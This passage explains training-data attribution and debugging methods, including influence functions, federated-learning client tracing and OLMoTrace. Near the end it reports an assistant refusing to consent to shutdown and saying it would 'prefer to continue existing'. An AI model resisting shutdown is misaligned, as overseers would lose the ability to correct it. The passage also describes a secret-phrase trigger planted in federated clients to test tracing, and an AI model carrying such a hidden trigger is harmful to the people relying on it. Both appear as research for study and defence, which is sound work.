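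This confirms that the large derivatives are accurate, but not that the small ones can be ignored as a group. After ten rounds with a damping of 0.85 and no negative weights, changing one account's starting rank by 1 changes the final ranks by a total of at most 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. In a graph of 83,306 accounts, that is an average of about two millionths per account. Most derivatives in a large graph must therefore be tiny, and a thousand fake accounts could together raise another account's rank noticeably even if each had a negligible derivative.

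### Changing a spam filter

Another case involved a spam filter for YouTube comments, which its developer had trained on 30,000 hand-labelled comments using a method from *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). Each word gets a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary messages, and the filter combines the scores into a probability that a comment is spam.

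The filter made many mistakes on comments from other videos. It gave a spam probability of 0.9997 to an ordinary comment about a Michael Jackson video, but only 0.13 to an advertisement for Geico car insurance. In the provenance graph for the first comment, "videos" was the most influential word and "my" the third. Ma and colleagues found this strange because ordinary YouTube comments often contain "videos", and they expected a filter to ignore words as common as "my". In the advertisement's graph, "Geico" and "auto-insurance" had scores of 0.4, the default for words not in the training data. They judged this too low after finding that uncommon words, such as company names, appeared more often in spam.

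They removed very common words and raised the default score to 0.8, with these results:

| Comments | Blocked before | Allowed before | Blocked after | Allowed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (737) | 523 | 214 | 724 | 13 |
| Ordinary (4,928) | 2,026 | 2,902 | 23 | 4,905 |

Accuracy rose from 60% to 99%. However, Ma and colleagues describe no separate test set, so they seem to have measured the improvement on the same comments that prompted the changes. A default score chosen after studying a set of comments will probably suit those comments, and the filter may do worse on new ones. The researchers also raised the accuracy of six other public spam filters from 57–78% to 92–98%, again without describing separate test data.

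The new default also reverses Graham's deliberate choice of 0.4, which he reached by trial and error on his own email. He reasoned that an unfamiliar word is "probably fairly innocent" because spammers tend to reuse the same vocabulary, and he considered losing a real message about ten times as bad as receiving spam. In his formula, a word scored 0.4 reduces the odds of spam by a third, while a word scored 0.8 multiplies them by four. Changing the two unknown words in the Geico comment from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise its spam probability from 0.13 to about 0.84, even without removing any common words. But the change would raise the odds of spam just as much for an ordinary comment with two unfamiliar names in it. The provenance graph showed where the default affected the result, but people had to decide whether the default was wrong.

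### Planted faults and faulty code

Ma and colleagues also planted faults in a Bayesian network for diagnosing lung cancer. A Bayesian network is a graph of conditional probabilities, and this one had 413 nodes for symptoms, habits and other facts about a patient. They changed several probabilities related to gender, for example raising one probability of coughing in men from 0.01 to 0.9, and the network began to misdiagnose patients.

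In the first provenance graph, the diagnosis depended fairly evenly on many nodes, so nothing looked suspicious. The researchers then examined the nodes that fed into those, and saw that gender influenced some of them much more than age did. They planted 12 more faults, and report that the graphs always showed where the faults were. But they knew where to look, because they had planted the faults themselves. An engineer who did not know might have stopped at the first graph, or not known how much gender should affect a cough.

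Ma and colleagues found a bug in a popular PageRank program on GitHub. The program gave one node a suspiciously low rank, and its provenance graph showed that no other node affected it, although others linked to it. A second node's rank depended on only some of its neighbours. From the two provenance graphs, the researchers worked out that the program treated outgoing links as incoming ones. The program gave reasonable results on graphs whose links have no direction, so users could easily have missed the bug. The researchers also reproduced five bugs that programmers had reported online, and found missing or wrong dependencies in each provenance graph. Such errors are the easiest to recognise, because an engineer only needs to know which nodes should be connected, not how strongly.

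### Where derivatives fall short

A derivative measures the effect of a small change in an input, which can differ from how much the input contributed. In Graham's formula, a word with a score of 0.5 has no effect on the spam probability, but its derivative is not zero because raising the score would raise the probability. Words with scores of 0.01 and 0.99 have the same derivative, although the first is strong evidence against spam and the second is strong evidence for it. Line thickness alone would therefore be misleading in LAMP's graphs for the spam filter, but the graphs also show each word's score, so an engineer can tell such words apart.

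Ma and colleagues acknowledge that derivatives measure influence poorly when an output rises and falls rapidly as an input changes, though they found little of this in graph algorithms. They also say that LAMP cannot help if someone chose the wrong dataset or algorithm, and that it may miss bugs that barely affect the derivatives. In the hospital example, where a join dropped most of the older patients, LAMP could measure the influence of only the patients who remained.

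The researchers tested programs of only 111 to 384 lines. Memory is another constraint, since a graph of 100,000 nodes can have 10 billion derivatives, one for each pair of starting and final values. The researchers could use only parts of some large datasets.

Ryan and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary software, where many operations have no derivative in the usual sense. Their method tries a few nearby values and measures how much the result changes. For instance, if a program multiplies a whole number by 4 and then takes the remainder after dividing by 4, the result is always 0. Basic tainting still marks the result as depending on the input, but this method gives a derivative of 0. On seven widely used programs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 20% higher than that of the best tainting system, and it added less than 5% to the running time.

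### Tracing a prediction to one of many hospitals

Derivatives can also help when several organisations train a neural network together. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the weights to a server. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and returns the combined model for another round. Hospitals can cooperate this way without sharing patients' scans, but if the combined model misreads a scan, an engineer at the server cannot search the training data for the cause.

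*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2025) presents a system that estimates which client contributed most to a prediction, using a method called neuron provenance. Each weight in the combined model is an average of the clients' weights, so the method can divide each neuron's weighted sum into one part per client.

Suppose hospital A has 300 scans and hospital B has 100, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1. Its weights are 0.5 and 1 in A's model, and 3 and −1 in B's.

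- A's part is 0.75 × (0.5·2 + 1·1) = 1.5.
- B's part is 0.25 × (3·2 − 1·1) = 1.25.

The two parts add up to 2.75, the sum that the combined model's neuron calculates. TraceFL then multiplies each part by the derivative of the prediction with respect to the neuron's output. If the derivative is 0.4, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. On a second neuron with a derivative of 2, parts of 0.2 for A and 1 for B would give scores of 0.4 and 2. B's total would then be 2.5 and A's would be 1, although A contributed more to the first neuron. TraceFL does this for all neurons, counts later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1. The inputs to each neuron must come from the combined model, because running each hospital's model separately would miss how the hospitals' weights interact.

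Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on four kinds of neural network with six datasets of images and text. When the combined model was right, TraceFL identified a responsible client 99% of the time. They counted an identification as correct if the client's training data contained the predicted label. Several clients can have the same label, so this is easier than finding the one client that mattered most. They also tested TraceFL with up to 1,000 clients, but only ten took part in a typical round, which kept the number of candidates small.

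The tests on wrong predictions are closer to debugging. The researchers mislabeled all of one client's examples of one category, for instance by marking a type of cancer tissue as fat. TraceFL identified the faulty client among ten 99% of the time. On the image datasets, an earlier system by the same researchers, *FedDebug* (2023), averaged 32%. FedDebug looks for clients whose neurons behave differently from the rest, and it had found a single faulty client 100% of the time in its own evaluation. It did worst when clients had very different mixes of labels, as hospitals with different specialties would, because a client can then stand out without being faulty. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds per search, compared with 1.1 seconds for FedDebug.

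These results come from one kind of planted fault in one client, so they do not show how well TraceFL would work if several hospitals had made different mistakes. Someone also has to notice the wrong prediction first, and because TraceFL narrows the search only to a client and not to a scan, the hospital then has to inspect its own labels. TraceFL also needs each client's weights, so it could not work in federated systems that use secure aggregation, which *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) describes as letting the server see only the combined update.

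TraceFL handles only classification, and its method would take too much computation for models that write text. Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ProToken* that tracking every neuron would take 500 billion calculations for a 100-token answer from a fairly small model with five clients. ProToken uses only certain layers near the end of the network, scores each client for each token, and adds up the scores. The researchers tested it by training two of six clients to respond to a secret phrase with a fixed refusal, so they knew which clients were responsible for that response. ProToken identified one of those two clients 98.6% of the time on average, while a random guess would be right 33% of the time. With 55 clients, 25 of which had learned the phrase, it was right 92% of the time with one model and 95% with another.

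The derivatives were essential to this. When the researchers used single layers, accuracy averaged 66% with derivatives and 36% without them, barely better than guessing. The task was also unusually clear-cut, because only clients trained on the secret phrase could have caused the refusal. The tests did not include ordinary answers, such as one about migraine treatment, which might draw on several hospitals' records and on what the model had learned before any of them trained it.

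## Tracing a prediction to training examples

TraceFL can trace a wrong prediction to one hospital, but the hospital still has to find the scans responsible. Tools that trace predictions to single training examples usually start from the question of how a prediction would change if an engineer retrained the model without a given example. For the comment filter, an engineer could delete one training comment, retrain, and see whether the spam probability of "Thanks, free link" is still 0.82. Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang used influence functions to estimate each example's effect from a single trained model.

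### The influence formula

Let *n* be the number of training examples, *θ* the model's weights, and *L*(*z*, *θ*) the loss on example *z*. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, *R*(*θ*), in which each example has a share of 1/*n*. Now let one example count slightly more, by an amount *ε*, so that training minimises

*R*(*θ*) + *ε*·*L*(*z*, *θ*)

If *ε* is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the example's share, which removes it from training. Four steps show how far the best weights move:

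1. The ground is level at the bottom of a valley. The gradient of *R* is therefore zero at the original weights, and the gradient of the whole expression is zero at the new ones.
2. Call the move from the old weights to the new ones Δ. If the move is small, the gradient of *R* changes from zero to about *H*Δ. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which give how quickly the slope for each weight changes as each weight changes. For a model with one weight, it is a single number, large if the valley is narrow and small if it is wide.
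3. The gradient of the whole expression at the new weights is therefore about *H*Δ + *ε*∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the example's loss at the original weights. This ignores the change in ∇*L*(*z*) during the move, which is negligible when *ε* is tiny.
4. Setting this to zero gives Δ ≈ −*ε*·*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, undoes multiplication by *H*, much as division does for ordinary numbers.

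Removing the example therefore moves the weights by about (1/*n*)·*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives the effect on that test example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*z*test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive result means that the model would do worse without the training example, so the example helped.

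An example that the model already fits well has a gradient close to zero, so it has little influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples. If thousands of comments contain "free", removing one hardly changes the word's weight because the others still constrain it, but if only two comments contain a word, removing one can change its weight a lot.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. These assumptions are realistic for the comment filter but not for most neural networks. The Hessian's size is another difficulty, since a model with only 7,840 weights has a Hessian with about 61 million entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient once per prediction, then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient.

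### An example with three numbers

Suppose a model has one weight, *θ*, which estimates the typical value of the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − *θ*)², so training sets *θ* to the mean, 4. The second derivative of this loss is always 1, so *H* is 1. The gradient for 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, so the formula gives a predicted change of (1/3)·(−5), or about −1.67, when 9 is removed. The actual change is −2.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

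The gap comes from the term dropped in step 3. The formula uses the curvature of all three losses, but only two remain after the removal, so the true curvature is 2/3 of the value in the formula. Dividing −1.67 by 2/3 gives the true change, −2.5. For the mean of *n* numbers, the prediction is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it would be only 0.1% too small. The error is harder to predict for neural networks, because their curvature also changes as the weights move.

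Now suppose that a test example has the value 2. The loss on it is ½(2 − 4)² = 2.

| Number removed | Change in estimate | Predicted change | Change in test loss | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.50 | +1.00 | +4.13 | +2.00 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +2.50 | +1.33 |
| 9 | −2.50 | −1.67 | −1.88 | −3.33 |

The predictions for the test loss are poor, and the last one is impossible because a loss of 2 cannot fall by 3.33. But they correctly show that 9 hurts the prediction and 1 helps it most, and an engineer needs only the order to decide which examples to inspect first.

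### Searching for flipped labels

Koh and Liang first checked the formula against actual retraining. They trained a simple classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and picked a test image that it misclassified. For the 500 most influential training images, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They then tried a small neural network with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging. Its Hessian did not meet the formula's assumptions, so they added a small constant, called damping, to make the inverse usable. The predicted and actual changes still had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

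In their main debugging experiment, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of the spam filter's 4,147 training emails and trained the filter on the result. To find the flipped labels without using any test data, they calculated each email's influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the filter would do on that email without training on it. A mislabelled email usually scores high, because the other emails support the opposite label. In the three-number example, these scores are 8.33 for the number 9, 3 for 1, and 1.33 for 2.

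They then simulated a person working down the list and correcting each flipped label. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the emails in order of training loss and in random order. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different labels flipped. Checking emails in order of influence uncovered more of the flipped labels for the same number of checks, and test accuracy recovered sooner.

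The experiment simulated the checks instead of having people read the emails. It used a record of which labels had been flipped, so every check gave the right answer, whereas a real reader would sometimes leave a wrong label in place or change a right one. The result therefore supports the order of the list, but it does not show how much a person would achieve with it. Randomly flipped labels are also easy to find because they contradict the correct labels on similar emails.

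### Influential examples can be correct

Suppose every comment containing "free" in the comment filter's training data is spam, except for one announcement of a free concert. The other comments lead the filter to fit the announcement badly, so the announcement has a high influence on its own loss even though its label is correct. A moderator who read it would leave the label unchanged, but a program that deleted the examples with the highest influence on their own loss would remove the only evidence that an ordinary comment can contain "free".

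In a hospital experiment, Koh and Liang left only four young children among the training patients. They then picked a child whom the model misjudged and calculated how much each of the roughly 20,000 training patients influenced that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, while the fourth pushed it in the right one. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of changing an example's features, also pointed to the feature that marked a patient as a child.

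This revealed what reading the weights had missed. But all four records were accurate. The fault was that Koh and Liang had removed 20 children from the training data, so those children could not appear in any ranking of it. An engineer would have to notice that the influential patients were all children, ask why there were so few, and find more.

Inspection can also fail because an influential example looks harmless or irrelevant. Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. In another experiment, they used influence functions to alter training images so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and left the correct labels unchanged. They targeted 591 test images one at a time, and for 335 of them, altering a single one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse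 the prediction.

### Starting from labels known to be right

Measuring a training example's influence on its own loss is convenient because it doesn't require stating what the model should do, but it works badly when the labeling errors are consistent with each other. If a moderator always marked polite disagreement as spam, each wrong label would look consistent with the rest, and showing that the labels are wrong would require information from outside the training data.

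Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, get this information from a small set of examples whose labels an expert has verified. Their program, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model agree with the trusted examples. The retrained model must also agree with the changed training labels. Trying every combination of labels is impractical, so DUTI lets each label become a mixture, such as 0.7 spam and 0.3 ordinary, and minimises

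loss on trusted examples + loss on training examples with the new labels + *γ* × amount of change to the labels

Each loss is an average, and *γ* sets the penalty for changing a label. DUTI starts with a penalty high enough that it changes very few labels, then halves the penalty repeatedly until it has flagged as many examples as the expert is willing to check. It ranks the examples by how early it flagged them and suggests a new label for each. The first step of this search is close to an influence-function calculation, but DUTI then retrains the model as the labels change.

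A small experiment shows why the retraining matters. The researchers drew 100 points along a wave and turned one of its peaks upside down, which made 24 of them wrong. They supplied three trusted points, all near one side of the inverted peak. DUTI flagged wrong points across the whole peak, while influence functions flagged only those near the trusted points and missed half.

The tests on real data also used simulated errors. In a test on loan applications, the researchers trained a classifier on 620 applicants over 25 and treated its decisions as correct. By that standard, 96 of the 340 labels in a separate training set were wrong. In a similar test on incomes, 218 of 1,000 labels were wrong. With 40 trusted examples in each test, DUTI found the errors more accurately than influence functions or a search for similar trusted examples. These results show that DUTI can recover the classifier's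 decisions, but not whether those decisions were fair.

In a third test, a network labelled 400 images of digits that the researchers had blurred, and got 133 wrong. Given 160 trusted images, DUTI proposed the correct digit for more than half of the errors within 200 attempts. Checking 200 of the 400 images at random would also find about half of the errors, but would not suggest the correct digit.

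DUTI assumes that the model disagrees with the trusted examples because some training labels are wrong. Zhang, Zhu and Wright show three cases where the disagreement has another cause: the model is too simple for the pattern, the model has overfitted, or the training data barely cover the region where the trusted examples lie. In all three, DUTI flags only correct labels. The hospital model is an example of the third case, so trusted records of young children could lead DUTI to propose changing accurate records. The researchers leave it to the expert to notice that the flagged labels are correct and look for another cause. The trusted examples must also be relevant to the problem. For example, verified spam about car insurance would not expose a moderator's bias against disagreement. In 2018 DUTI could handle only a few thousand training examples.

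### Starting from a complaint

People often see only a total, not the individual predictions behind it. In *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020) describe a marketing company whose customers watch a chart of how many shoppers a model predicts will leave. If the line suddenly drops, a customer can say that the number is too low without knowing which predictions are wrong.

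Their system, Rain, accepts such complaints about the results of database queries that use a model's predictions. A user can state that a value should be higher, lower or equal to some number, or that a row should not appear. Rain then looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal, followed by retraining, would resolve the complaint. An exact search could require retraining the model for every subset, so Wu and colleagues developed two shortcuts.

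TwoStep uses a standard solver to find the fewest predictions that would have to change to satisfy a complaint, then uses influence functions to find the training examples behind them. Its weakness is that many different changes may satisfy the same complaint. If an editor says that the filter should have blocked 200 comments yesterday instead of 300, the solver can pick any 100 of the blocked comments, and the filter may have been right to block most of those.

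Holistic avoids choosing by replacing each yes-or-no prediction with the model's probability, so the total changes smoothly with the model's weights. Suppose the filter gives three comments spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The filter blocks two, but Holistic counts them as 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1. If the editor says the count should be 1, Holistic measures the error as (2.1 − 1)² and uses influence functions to estimate how removing each training example would change this error. In the experiments, Rain removed the ten highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and repeated these steps.

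Wu and colleagues planted systematic errors in several datasets and scored each method on how well it placed those errors at the top of its list, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Planted error | Order of training loss | Influence on own loss | TwoStep | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the matching pairs of publication records labelled as different | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Every email containing "http" labelled as spam | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
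| Every email containing "deal" labelled as spam | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The third column uses the same kind of score that worked well in Koh and Liang's experiment, and the emails also come from Enron. The main difference is that Koh and Liang flipped labels at random, while a rule produced these errors. The model learned the rule, so the wrong labels no longer stood out. Holistic did better in every case, but its scores for the emails were still low. The "http" rule was especially hard because 76% of the emails it affected were already spam, which left few wrong labels to find.

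A single complaint about a total can be as useful as many corrections of individual predictions. In a test with digits, the researchers relabelled a tenth of the 1s as 7s. Holistic scored almost 1 with one complaint about the number of 1s, while TwoStep needed more than 200 individually corrected predictions to reach 0.87. Combining complaints can also help. When the errors affected only low-earning men in their forties, complaints about men and about people in their forties worked better together than separately.

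The researchers generated the complaints from the true answers, so the simulated users were nearly always right. When they tested inaccurate complaints, Holistic performed reasonably well if the user gave the wrong number but the right direction, and badly if the user asked for a lower number when it should have been higher. Even if a complaint is correct, the examples removed to resolve it may not be wrong. Deleting correctly labelled spam could resolve an editor's complaint that too many comments are blocked, so someone still has to read the examples before deleting them permanently.

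### Do the estimates match retraining?

DUTI retrains as it searches and Rain retrains after every ten deletions, so both are better protected against errors in the influence estimates than an engineer who relies on a single set. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using networks of increasing size. They mostly used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

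On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 neurons to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. For one small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The estimates were much less accurate for training examples with low influence than for the most influential ones. This is less of a problem for an engineer who inspects only the top of the list.

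With ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable standard here. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the method of checking was at fault more generally. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times, found no significant effect of width or depth, and noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. To save time, both teams had removed an example and continued training from the existing weights. Epifano and colleagues found that the test loss of a larger network then jumped sharply, which suggests that the network was leaving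 its original solution altogether. The formula describes only small moves, so it could not have predicted the result. Their findings weaken the claim that width and depth cause the failures, but they also found that the estimates ranked examples poorly for larger networks.

### A different counterfactual

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between the estimates and retraining into five parts:

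- **Starting point.** A network retrained from scratch may settle on a different solution from one that continues from its existing weights.
- **Damping.** The constant that makes the Hessian usable also acts as a penalty on moving far from the existing weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, continuing it changes the network even when nobody removes an example.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The formula treats the effect of a removal as proportional to the example's share, as it did with the number 9.
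- **Approximate arithmetic.** Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks they tested. Those three are differences between two questions, and only the last two are calculation errors. Basu and colleagues had found that the starting point made little difference in their own check, so the two teams disagree about its effect.

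Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on one example, while penalising any change in the network's predictions on the training data and any large change in the weights. It therefore measures the effect of making the network partly unlearn one example while otherwise staying as it is. The table gives the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and three possible standards for networks trained on MNIST.

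| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from existing weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from removing only 20 examples, so the small and negative values are probably noise. An appendix gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same comparison. The high values in the last column are more consistent, though agreement in ranking was lower for some networks, such as LeNet (0.52).

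Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", and that answering this question is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. This is plausible because a wrong label should stand out when a network unlearns it. But the new standard does not make the estimates better at predicting the result of retraining. An engineer who deletes 50 suspicious examples and retrains from scratch will get one of the results in the first column, and can only find out whether the deletion fixed the problem by testing the new model.

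Later work has largely accepted the redefinition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents it as a remedy for the original form's poor performance in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which replaces the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and adds damping. The damped matrix always has a usable inverse, unlike the Hessian of a neural network.

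### Following the training run

Another remedy is to define the removal of an example more precisely. Training consists of many steps, each using a small batch of examples. Trajectory-based attribution estimates how the final model would differ if one example had been missing from one particular step and everything else had stayed the same. It calculates the immediate change in the weights, then follows that change through each later step. This does not require training to have converged, but the engineer needs a log of the batches and step sizes, and the intermediate weights.

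In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the formulas in these methods assumed each training step simply moves the weights against the gradient, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which also averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with actual retraining on MNIST. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

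| Network | Learning rate | Old formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

The new formula did better in every test, including tests on language models with up to about a billion weights. Its results still depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The largest relative improvement was for the convolutional network at a rate of 0.001, where the correlation rose sixfold but only to 0.090, which is too low to be a useful guide for inspection.

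Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of a removal is linear at each training step. Larger steps increase each error, and the errors accumulate over more steps. Even at the highest learning rate, the estimates ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few training steps remained. They are therefore more reliable for data used near the end of training than for, say, a mislabelled batch that the network saw at the start.

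The counterfactual also leaves an example out of only one training step. Training usually goes through the data many times, so this does not show what would happen if the model had never seen the example. However, Deng and colleagues provide a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On small networks, its ranking of the errors correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking, high enough for an engineer to tell which scores need checking by retraining.

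## Tracing a language model's output to its training sources

An engineer who asks where a language model's bad answer came from may want to know which training text resembles the answer, which training text caused it, or which dataset led the model to give answers of that kind.

Suppose a chatbot for cleaning advice tells a user to "mix bleach and vinegar for a powerful clean", which would release poisonous chlorine gas. Its developer first trained the model on web pages (pretraining), then on a small collection of cleaning questions and answers (fine-tuning).

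| Question | Answer for this response |
|---|---|
| Which text resembles it? | A safety leaflet that says "Never mix bleach and vinegar" |
| Which text caused it? | Forum posts on the web whose writers describe pouring both into one bucket |
| Which dataset taught the model to answer this way? | The cleaning collection, which consists of short, cheerful tips and never mentions vinegar |

Deleting the leaflet would remove a warning and might make the chatbot more dangerous. Deleting the cleaning collection would change the tone of the chatbot's advice but not what it learned from the forum. Only deleting the forum posts has a chance of fixing the fault.

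### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that highlights the parts of an OLMo response that occur word for word in that data. For one model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

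1. It finds the longest passages of the response that occur in the training data. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so a response of 458 tokens would have 23.
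3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores them by the words they share with the user's prompt and the response. The highest-ranking ones get the strongest highlighting.

Reading through trillions of tokens for every response would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. For the leaflet's sentence alone, the list would be:

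- and vinegar
- bleach and vinegar
- mix bleach and vinegar
- never mix bleach and vinegar
- vinegar

The program checks the response from the word "mix" onward by finding where "mix bleach and vinegar for a powerful clean" would belong in this list, just after the third entry. In a sorted list, the entry with the longest matching beginning is always next to that place, so the program only has to compare the phrase with the two entries on either side. It finds a four-word match. Starting from "bleach" gives a three-word match, which the program discards because the longer match contains it. The searches for different starting words run at the same time, and the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

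The match in this example leaves out the word "never". A user who opens the leaflet will see that it contradicts the chatbot, but a user who sees only the highlighting might think the chatbot's advice has a source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. In one of their examples, a model outputs that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace finds the same words in a web page. The user can follow the link and judge whether the website is reliable. OLMoTrace would highlight a false date copied from an unreliable site in the same way.

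Liu and colleagues also asked an expert to rate the relevance of the retrieved documents in 98 conversations, on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. They later improved the settings using ratings from the language model GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's. Both sets of ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, so the bleach leaflet would score well.

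A missing match is also weak evidence that an output has no source in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and the remaining fragments occurred in many unrelated files. On these snippets, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

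Matches can also cluster in the parts of a response that matter least to the person debugging it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference, but an engineer investigating why the model judged an act to be wrong would have had almost no matched text from the decision to inspect.

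Comparing meanings instead of exact words helps with paraphrases, but it still picks out documents that are similar but were not the source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, measured this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. They trained nine language models on these texts, asked them questions, and tried to find the article behind each response. The best of eleven search methods placed a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking program they trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2%. For indirect questions, the figures were 12.0% and 17.7%.

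Li and colleagues intend these lists for human reviewers and say that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the output. With the better method, a reviewer who read all ten documents would fail to find the source in nearly half of cases, and might mistake an anti-document for it.

### Influence estimates for large models

Researchers adapted influence functions to language models to investigate which training text caused a response. Until 2023, no one had used them on a network with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended them to 52 billion parameters by reducing the computation needed for two steps.

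The first computational difficulty is inverting the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian would have a trillion entries. An approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its Hessian from two smaller tables, each with a million entries in this example. One table describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the result to fit the original Hessian better.

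The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for every training text that might have influenced the output. The researchers calculated each gradient once and used it for dozens of questions at a time, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with this response but had little to do with it. One was a news report on Israeli coalition politics containing the words "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks the crew why they must leave. Another influential text for this model described a man dying of thirst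 in a desert.

The researchers saw the wish to go on living as a common theme in these texts. This reading is plausible, but they did not test it by removing such stories, retraining the model, and checking whether it would then accept being shut down. They checked EK-FAC against Bae and colleagues' partial-unlearning standard rather than against retraining. The response also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the estimates were for the pretrained model, so the estimates could not show whether fine-tuning had taught the assistant to object.

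The study also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, so an engineer may not be able to fix a fault by deleting a few documents.

### Suppressing toxic text

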